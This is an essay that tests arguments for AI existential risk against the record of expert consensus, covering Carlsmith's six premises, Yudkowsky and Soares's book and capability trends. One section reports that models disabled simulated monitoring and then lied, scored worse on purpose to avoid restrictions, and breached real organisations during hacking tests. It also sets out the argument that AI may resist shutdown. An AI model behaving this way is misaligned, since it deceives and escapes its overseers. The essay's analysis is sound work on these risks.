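Since nobody has a list of all the dissenters, another approach is to ask how often expert agreement has turned out to be mistaken. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the opening chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers says that no scientific claim has ever been overturned after meeting two conditions: at least 95% of the relevant scientists were willing to call it an established fact, and their community was large, international and diverse.

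Vickers deliberately chose a high threshold. In *When is a Fact a Fact?*, an interview with Jana Bacevic, he calls agreement of about 80% weak and says claims in the social sciences rarely meet it. His best evidence comes from cases where scientists agreed about something before anyone could observe it. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he cites the double helix of DNA, the ring shape of benzene and the movement of continents. Better instruments later let scientists check these directly, and the consensus was right each time.

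Glenn Branch's review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2024) describes how Vickers handles apparent counterexamples. One is the old belief that continents stay in place, which Vickers says met neither of his conditions. Another is nineteenth-century physics, which relativity and quantum mechanics replaced. Vickers replies that about 99% of physicists were men, so their community wasn't diverse. He admits that this may look like an evasion, and Branch agrees. The diversity condition is supposed to concern perspectives, but Vickers never defines diversity of perspectives, and he would have to show that a community of men lacked it. If a defender can always say afterwards that a mistaken community wasn't diverse enough, no example can count against the rule.

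Even if Vickers is right that no such claim has failed, we can't turn "none" into a rate without knowing how many claims have qualified. If 300 unrelated claims had met both conditions and survived, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the middle of the twentieth century, so most of the claims have had little time to fail. Nobody polled the physicists of 1890 or the gastroenterologists of 1980, so for most of history the percentages of scientists who agreed are guesses. Vickers has set up an institute to survey scientists around the world, which should make the rule easier to test.

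His rule is still useful as a rough guide. Someone who denies that HIV causes AIDS is rejecting a kind of claim that has rarely, if ever, been overturned. That isn't true of someone who rejects a view held by 80% of specialists, though that doesn't make her probably right. Branch points out that Vickers offers a sufficient condition for accepting a claim, so a claim that doesn't meet it may still be sound.

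### When a leading scientist dies

The record is missing challenges that nobody made, as well as some that failed. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The researchers compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

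After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields, and papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. The increase was greatest for the most influential work, with newcomers publishing an estimated 38% more papers that went on to rank in the top 1% by citations. Most of these newcomers had done little or no work in the field while the star was alive.

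The stars do not seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main government funding panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. If so, the agreement within a field partly reflects who decided to stay away, and anyone who counts the specialists on each side will overestimate the number of independent judgments.

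But the newcomers mostly worked on the field's usual questions with newer ideas, and they seldom overturned its established beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than beginners to accept revolutionary theories. Their own results, which cover only the life sciences, are a good reason to think some useful challenges never get made, but they don't show how many of those would have been correct.

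### Successful theories that scientists replaced

Some philosophers have tried to estimate how often whole theories fail. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that had worked well in their time but relied on things that don't exist. One held that heat was a fluid called caloric, and another that light travelled through an ether. He suggested that for every successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, we could find about six whose entities we now reject. If that is typical, we should expect scientists to abandon many of today's successful theories. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

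Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a different version, based on the limits of scientists' imagination. Researchers usually accept a theory because it does better than the alternatives they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced it, even though that theory would have fitted their evidence just as well. Darwin, for instance, worked out a theory of heredity without seriously considering anything like the modern one.

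Scientific realists, who think that our best theories are at least roughly true, reply that Laudan's list is too generous. Many of the theories on it never predicted anything new, and the list is much shorter without them. Realists also argue that the parts responsible for a theory's success tend to survive. Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, which he derived by assuming the ether existed, are still in use. But those parts are much easier to identify afterwards, which weakens this reply. *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, which defends a realist position, concedes that a successful prediction shows only that a hypothesis is partly true, and that we can't tell in advance exactly which parts will last.

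The dispute may matter less for well-established facts than for deep theories. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers points out that most critics of realism also accept that humans evolved from fish and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms, in some cases because no plausible alternative is left to think of.

Laudan's ratio has the same problem as a list of famous mavericks, since he chose his examples instead of drawing them from a complete set. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that both sides need to know what share of all candidate theories are true, and that nobody does. Even a strict test will let through many false theories if nearly all the candidates are false, but if a good share are true, most of those that pass will be true.

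Even if most theories are eventually replaced, a dissenter's alternative may still be worse than the theory it rejects. A French critic in 1720 was right that Newton's theory of gravity wasn't the last word, but he probably believed that whirlpools of invisible matter carried the planets around the Sun, which was much further from the truth. Einstein's theory, which later replaced Newton's, gave almost exactly the same predictions for nearly everything astronomers had measured. The history of replaced theories is a good reason to doubt that a field's deepest explanations are final, but it doesn't make a rival claim, such as that Venus nearly hit the Earth in the time of Moses, any more likely.

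## Is the AI existential risk claim one claim or many?

Marshall and Warren's claim required specialists to be wrong about one disease, while Velikovsky's required astronomers, geologists and historians all to be wrong. The claim that AI threatens human survival could be like either one, depending on how many separate things must be true for it to hold. Writers have stated the argument with as few as one premise and as many as six, put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from about 3% to near certainty, and made different claims about what will happen.

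### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimates the probability that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a credence, assuming the premises above it are true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

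| Premise | Credence | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power over people would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
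| Some systems in use do seek power like this and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five credences by only about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, would be enough to get there. He calls his numbers unstable and says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he used high-end credences for every premise, he got about 40%.

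He also points out that the product is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or use a system that didn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

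The product of Carlsmith's six credences is a lower bound only if those credences are right, and he gives two reasons they might be too high. Visions of the future as specific as this one are usually wrong, and the people he talks to most about the subject are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He has tried to allow for both, but says this is hard.

### The same beliefs as six ways to escape

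In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument as a list of ways catastrophe could fail to happen. His credences imply a 35% chance that the systems won't be possible by 2070, a 13% chance that they will be possible but nobody will have a strong incentive to build them, and a 31% chance that people will want them but safe ones won't be much harder to build. The remaining possibilities are that the damage stays below a trillion dollars (7%), that it passes that level but doesn't disempower humanity (8%), and that humanity loses power but this isn't a catastrophe (0.3%). The six chances add up to about 95%.

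The two lists express the same beliefs, so if a person's answer changes when she rewrites the argument this way, either her numbers were already inconsistent or she has changed her mind about something.

Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. He thinks this does little to rule out bias, because he was already used to the six-premise version. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits his first premise into three claims: that AI systems will be highly capable, that they will pursue goals over long periods, and that they will know they are AI systems.

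A rewritten version of an argument must keep the same outcome as the original. Carlsmith's 95% includes futures in which AI destroys humanity in 2071 or in some way his premises don't cover, so it is not the chance that AI turns out well. He is also estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which could happen without anyone being killed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate outcomes. Two people who seem to disagree about how likely "AI catastrophe" is may be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

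### A thesis that begins with "if"

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the single claim in the title. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans, built with anything close to current techniques. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book Review*, would put "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

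This thesis doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, treats that as a separate claim, along with the book's recommendation that humanity take dramatic action to stop until it has better methods. A reader who expects governments to ban the technology in time could accept the thesis and still think extinction unlikely.

To compare Carlsmith with the book, we need a conditional estimate from him too. His credences imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe if the systems he describes become possible and people have strong incentives to build them. Yudkowsky avoids giving numbers, but Harms guesses that he would put the chance at around 99% if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. The comparison is rough because a superintelligence would be more powerful than some of the systems Carlsmith has in mind,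 and because he leaves room for decades of progress in making AI safe. But a large gap remains even when both sides assume that people will be able to build dangerous AI and will want to.

A single sentence can also rest on several premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review adds two more that, in the reviewer's view, the authors take for granted. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, counts only three.

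Some of these premises could be true in many ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues this about the premise that AI with general scientific ability would quickly outperform humans. Greater speed might be enough by itself, as might greater mathematical ability or any of several other advantages. A critic who shows that AI won't have one of these advantages has not refuted the premise.

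### Five stages and 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*. He gives humanity five chances to escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training keeps them from being catastrophically misaligned
- a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods solve the problem
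- a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the AI down
- a 20% chance that the AI couldn't kill or disempower everyone anyway

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog finds this horrifying, since it would make a misaligned superintelligence more likely to kill you than a car accident is. He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy but thinks he has avoided it, because at each stage he assumes that the earlier escapes have failed.

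Harms doesn't think he has. He suggests merging the two stages about alignment, which together give a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Merging them leaves the final answer at 2.6%. But it is easier to judge whether 91% is too confident than whether two separate figures of 70% are, and anyone who thinks 91% is too high should lower at least one of the two figures.

Harms's best objection is to the 70% for more sophisticated methods. That figure applies only if ordinary training has already failed, yet some of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for optimism, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward), are part of ordinary training. He has counted them twice, which would be a mistake however he divided the argument.

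Harms is less convincing about the chance of a shutdown. He lists five things that would have to happen: the AI does something scary, people notice, they unite to stop it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three. This is a fair way to tease Bentham's Bulldog, who used the same arithmetic against the book. But governments alarmed enough to unite against an AI would probably also be willing to ban the technology, so treating the five as independent makes a shutdown look less likely than it is.

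Another of Harms's examples shows that dividing up survival can just as easily produce an alarming number. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then only 37%, but someone who estimated the whole century at once might give a different number.

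Harms would replace the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might be fine. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply about a 97% chance that it will be fine if someone builds it. So regrouping his stages isolates what he and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about, but doesn't bring him closer to their view. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, assuming someone builds a superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed.

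Part of the dispute is about what would count against the book. Bentham's Bulldog's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes futures in which governments ban it. A ban would make extinction less likely, but it would not be evidence against a thesis about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. He also gives a separate 8% chance to disasters in which bad people control an AI that obeys them, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms thinks such a disaster would fit the book's thesis because everyone would still be dead. Harms admits that this is close to defending a bold claim by retreating to an easier one, and he is right, since most of the book's argument is about what an AI would want.

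### Stories in which humanity survives

Bentham's Bulldog's stages list ways humanity might be saved. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne organise their analysis the same way in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Their two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of the premises is false. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which they call a technical plateau, or humanity might ban the research, a cultural plateau. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

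The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that people usually start by assuming humanity will survive and then ask how likely a disaster is. Cappelen and colleagues instead assume powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it.

The arithmetic is the same from either starting point, because destruction still requires all four stories to fail. If someone gives each story a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, she should put the chance of destruction at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If she gives each story only a 10% chance, the chance of destruction is about 66%. But someone who feels that humanity will somehow survive must now say which of the stories she is relying on, and she may find that she doesn't have much confidence in any of them.

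Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right together. There has to be a way to use advanced AI to protect the world, and researchers have to solve alignment in time. The organisation that builds the AI has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and it mustn't leak the technology to less careful people. For reasons like these, he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

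He accepts that these requirements are connected, since if humanity were competent enough to meet one, it would probably meet the others. So the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he has underestimated human competence, however many requirements he lists.

Cappelen and colleagues can be right that any one of several stories would save us, and Soares can be right that survival needs many things to go right, because each story has requirements of its own. For alignment to work, researchers have to find a method and developers have to use it. For a ban to work, governments have to agree to it and then enforce it. If these were the only two stories, we could write:

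survival = (method and use) or (agreement and enforcement)

catastrophe = (no method or no use) and (no agreement or no enforcement)

Humanity survives if all the conditions of at least one survival story hold, while a catastrophe requires every such story to fail on at least one condition. Counting the conditions for each outcome therefore doesn't show which is more likely.

Counting the ways to fail doesn't help much either. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that alignment will be hard partly because there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong. A long word also has one correct spelling and thousands of wrong ones, but most adults spell most words correctly. The difficulty depends on how good people are at finding the right answer. Growiec and Prettner's other reasons, such as the possibility that there will be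 no second attempt, bear on this more directly.

### Counting premises on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied spoken arguments about AI. They used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include AI researchers and executives. The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the median chain of reasoning had five premises. Guests gave an average of 5.85 premises for pessimistic conclusions, 5.47 for optimistic ones and 5.33 for neutral ones. Pessimistic conclusions still had more premises than neutral ones after the researchers controlled for topic, date, and the speaker's profession and gender. These averages cover every AI topic in the interviews, including jobs and friendship, not just existential risk.

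The difference is tiny, so it gives little reason to conclude that pessimists have more to prove. If every premise were necessary and had a 90% chance of being true, an extra 0.38 of a premise would make a conclusion only about 4% less likely.

The count also treats all premises as equally doubtful. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One of his premises, that perpetual motion machines are impossible, doesn't weaken his argument. Another, that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building such a machine, is far more doubtful. An argument with five premises that are each 99% likely gives its conclusion a 95% chance, while an argument with a single premise that is 30% likely gives it only 30%.

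How the premises fit together also matters, because an extra premise makes a conclusion less secure if the argument needs it, but more secure if it provides another route to the conclusion. Yampolskiy's premises form a single argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks people can manage the risks, reached his conclusion by three separate routes. One is that AI assistants will filter out manipulative messages from other AIs, and new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If that route fails, another may still support his conclusion.

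People may also give more reasons because they expect more resistance, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to. For 76% of conclusions, the models inferred at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two people checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers, but nobody assessed whether the premises were true.

The study is more informative about where the two sides disagree. On existential risk, they mostly disagreed about causes and predictions, and seldom about values or present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to a few questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If that is typical, someone who disputes a dozen of LeCun's statements may disagree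 with him about only two or three underlying questions, and multiplying her doubts about all twelve as if they were independent would exaggerate how much she has to prove.

### Three strengths of the claim

A person who says that AI threatens human survival may mean that the risk isn't negligible, that it is substantial, or that catastrophe is nearly certain. These claims have no agreed boundaries, but the table takes a plausible probability for each and shows what credence a person would need to give each of Carlsmith's six premises to reach it, if they gave all six the same credence.

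| Claim | Chance of catastrophe | Credence needed in each premise |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not negligible | 0.1% | 32% |
| The risk is substantial | 10% | 68% |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | 95% | 99% |

Someone can doubt every premise and still think the risk isn't negligible. A critic who rejects this weak claim has to be almost sure that some premise is false, or fairly sure that several are. The critic may be right to be so sure, since a premise doesn't deserve a credence of 32% merely because nobody has refuted it. Even the weak claim may be enough to justify action. Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should invest heavily in preventing an AI catastrophe even if it is unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but agrees with them that the world should do much more about the risk.

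Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10% is an example of the claim that the risk is substantial. It contradicts experts who think the danger is tiny, but not those who think each of the two most contested premises is more likely false than true, as Carlsmith himself did when he gave each a probability of 40%.

Near certainty requires much more. To put the chance of destruction at 95%, a person can give each of the four survival stories only about a 1% chance, assuming the others before it have failed. She then disagrees with anyone who gives even one of them a substantial chance, whether a computer scientist who expects progress to stall or a political scientist who expects governments to act. She might base all four estimates on one reason, such as Soares's low opinion of human competence, but scientific obstacles could stop AI however incompetent people are. And if there is a 10% chance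 she is wrong about human competence, much of her case has a 10% chance of failing at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis requires less than this, because it assumes that someone builds a superintelligence. Scientific obstacles and successful bans then no longer matter, and only alignment and oversight have to fail. To be 95% sure of the thesis, a person still has to give alignment and oversight each less than a 3% chance of succeeding. Harms thinks a non-expert should not finish the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody should become extremely confident of a controversial claim by reading a single book about it.

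## Which AI risk premises contradict established findings and which go beyond them

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% disagrees with many experts' forecasts, but she rejects the established findings of their fields only if one of her premises contradicts them.

Suppose engineers have hung weights of up to 10 kilograms from a steel spring and found that it stretches one centimetre per kilogram. The claim that 5 kilograms will stretch it by 20 centimetres contradicts an established result. The claim that 50 kilograms will stretch it by 50 centimetres is an extrapolation, a claim about conditions beyond those in which anyone has tested the supporting findings. The engineers have no result on whether the spring will sell well.

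Someone who extrapolates from measurements of a spring accepts every measurement but may still be wrong, because an overloaded spring bends permanently out of shape. Engineers know this from studying how steel fails. A claim can therefore go beyond one set of tests and contradict another.

### Rutherford and Szilard

In 1932 two physicists in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), while each proton carried perhaps half a million. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast protons hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. At that rate, the beam would use about 30,000 times as much energy as the splits released.

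In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that this was a very poor way of producing energy, and that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the talk and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron could make a nucleus release energy and two more neutrons, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, without a beam to keep the process going. After 80 rounds, one neutron would have caused about a million billion billion reactions.

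Szilard didn't have to dispute any of Rutherford's measurements, which concerned protons in a beam. Europhysics News (2011) notes that Rutherford's remark is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction. In some accounts of the talk, Rutherford also limited the remark to the methods and knowledge of the time. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), the historian John Jenkin thinks he knew neutrons might work and played down atomic power because he feared its use in war.

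But Szilard had little reason to think he was right just because his idea agreed with the known results. When he applied for a patent in 1934, he knew of no element that would behave as he needed. One reaction he suggested, in beryllium, takes in more energy than it gives out, and others relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Physicists in 1934 could reasonably think his idea would probably fail.

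The evidence changed in the winter of 1938–39, when chemists and physicists in Germany and Sweden worked out that neutrons can split uranium. Even then Enrico Fermi, one of the leading experts, dismissed the idea of a chain reaction as "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% wasn't remote. Fermi himself produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942. The story is a fair warning against treating unlikely dangers as impossible.

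Lewis's example of the explosives experts and the physicists is similar. In the early 1940s, explosives experts knew how much energy atoms release when they form new chemical bonds, and they were right that no chemical explosive could be thousands of times stronger than existing ones. But they had no results on splitting nuclei, which releases millions of times more energy per atom. The Manhattan Project physicists contradicted the experts' opinion but not their findings. Lewis suggests an outsider could have noticed that the American and German governments sided with the physicists.

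He also mentions astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it. When an expert dismisses a premise about AI, we can ask which finding rules it out and under what conditions anyone has tested that finding.

### How far the capability trend goes

The argument for AI existential risk depends on AI becoming much more capable. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given system fails half the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled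 every 89 days since 2024.

These figures have limits. A system that fails half the time isn't reliable, and Bengio and colleagues say that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete only tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Success in software may not carry over to work that is harder to check. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

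Suppose the true figure is now 16 hours, and someone predicts systems that can do tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Reaching that would take seven more doublings, or about four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster. If the trend has a 10% chance of ending at each doubling, the next doubling has a 90% chance of happening, but the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

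No established result in computer science shows that AI can't outperform people at most tasks. Some philosophers' arguments that machines can never match human thought are at least as controversial as the premise that AI could outperform us. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically by 2030.

### Misaligned behaviour in tests and incidents

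Researchers have already seen AI systems acquire aims that nobody intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. In another experiment they describe, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing those people without becoming more accurate.

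Other results are more worrying. Models instructed to achieve a goal at all costs have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models have scored worse than usual on ability tests when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. Leading models can also often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

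In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of such behaviour in the laboratory, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Later that year it also happened outside the laboratory. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

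These were hacking tests, so breaking into something was part of the task. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable systems will sometimes cross limits their developers thought they had set, but much weaker evidence that such systems would try to take power from humanity.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for that larger claim, which is theoretical. Whatever an AI system's final goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources, so it may resist attempts to shut it down or correct it. This is plausible, but no field has established how strongly very capable systems would behave this way. The experiments and incidents all involve systems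 that people could still stop.

### Rapid self-improvement

Some versions of the argument add that AI will improve itself too fast for people to respond. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the growth rates this would require. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. If intelligence doubled every two years instead, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't say that explosive growth is physically impossible.

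Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Unlike Sagan, he defines "extraordinary". He means that the claim has a low prior probability, or is improbable before we look at the evidence offered for it.

He thinks explosive growth is improbable partly because rapid growth often slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion. Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the power of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by greatly increasing their spending, because research became eighteen times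 less productive.

AI progress could accelerate despite these diminishing returns, because better AI could also do more research. Whether it does depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the rate at which AI does research. If every doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, it takes 0.8 times as long (1.6/2). The doublings take 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on. However many there are, the total never exceeds five years, so growth is explosive. If every doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research, it takes 1.25 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about seven and a half years.

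Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They use a fuller model, in which higher output also pays for more research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists also treat the strength of the feedback as decisive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

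Two of the nine discuss the paper in a note for METR (2026). They are least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up with more capable AI. They say that shortages of data or computing power, or the need to run experiments, could end an acceleration early. But they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their own estimates very loose.

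Thorstad's historical evidence comes from research by people, so he is extrapolating when he applies it to research by machines, as the economists are when they model it. His evidence is still a good reason not to assume an intelligence explosion, and failing to rule one out doesn't show that it is likely. The risk argument doesn't have to include an explosion, and none of Carlsmith's six premises mentions one. But gradual improvement would give people more chances to notice and correct failures, so someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe relies more on an explosion.

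### Molecular machines and the power to defeat humanity

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines could build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. Yudkowsky has used it to illustrate how a superintelligence might suddenly overpower humanity.

In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's machines could never work. He thought a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay attached. In an exchange published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already assemble molecules without them. Smalley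 answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that Drexler hadn't explained what chemistry his machines would use instead.

Smalley thought Drexler's proposal contradicted chemistry, while Drexler thought it only went beyond what chemists had tried. The proposal is a long extrapolation. Living cells prove that some molecular machines are possible, but not the much more versatile ones Drexler described. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

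Even if Smalley was right, AI might overpower humanity through hacking or persuasion, or because people had put it in charge of things they depend on. But it would still need people to provide electricity, chips and repairs. Nanotechnology could quickly replace that labour. Without a quick replacement, an AI would have to wait until robots could do the work before it could survive without people, and people would have longer to see the danger. Someone who rejects the nanotechnology premise can still think that AI might overpower humanity, but should be less confident that it would happen suddenly.

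### Intelligence and moral truth

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It seems to conflict with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. If moral realism is true, perhaps a superintelligence would discover that killing everyone is wrong, and so wouldn't do it. Similarly, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

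Moral realism doesn't imply this by itself. The AI would also have to discover the moral truth, and the discovery would have to change what it did. Some philosophers think that anyone who judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, but in a 2009 survey only 35% favoured this view and 30% the opposite. Even if the view is right, the motivation may be weak, since people often do what they believe is wrong.

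Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.6 to moral realism, 0.7 to a superintelligence discovering the moral truth if there is one, and 0.3 to its acting on what it discovers. She should then give only about 0.13 to humanity being safe for this reason. Even that figure assumes that the moral truth favors our survival. If morality requires maximizing happiness, a superintelligence might conclude that it ought to replace us with beings who are easier to make happy.

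A moral realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, and no established result in philosophy rules it out. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Showing that the risk is serious also requires evidence about which goals training is likely to produce.

### AI as a normal technology

People can accept all the measurements of AI progress and still base their forecasts on other evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technologies such as electricity. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons. They think that businesses will be slow to rely on AI where mistakes are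 dangerous, and that audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may do can keep people in control.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, and that AI companies can use it to speed up their own research without waiting for anyone else.

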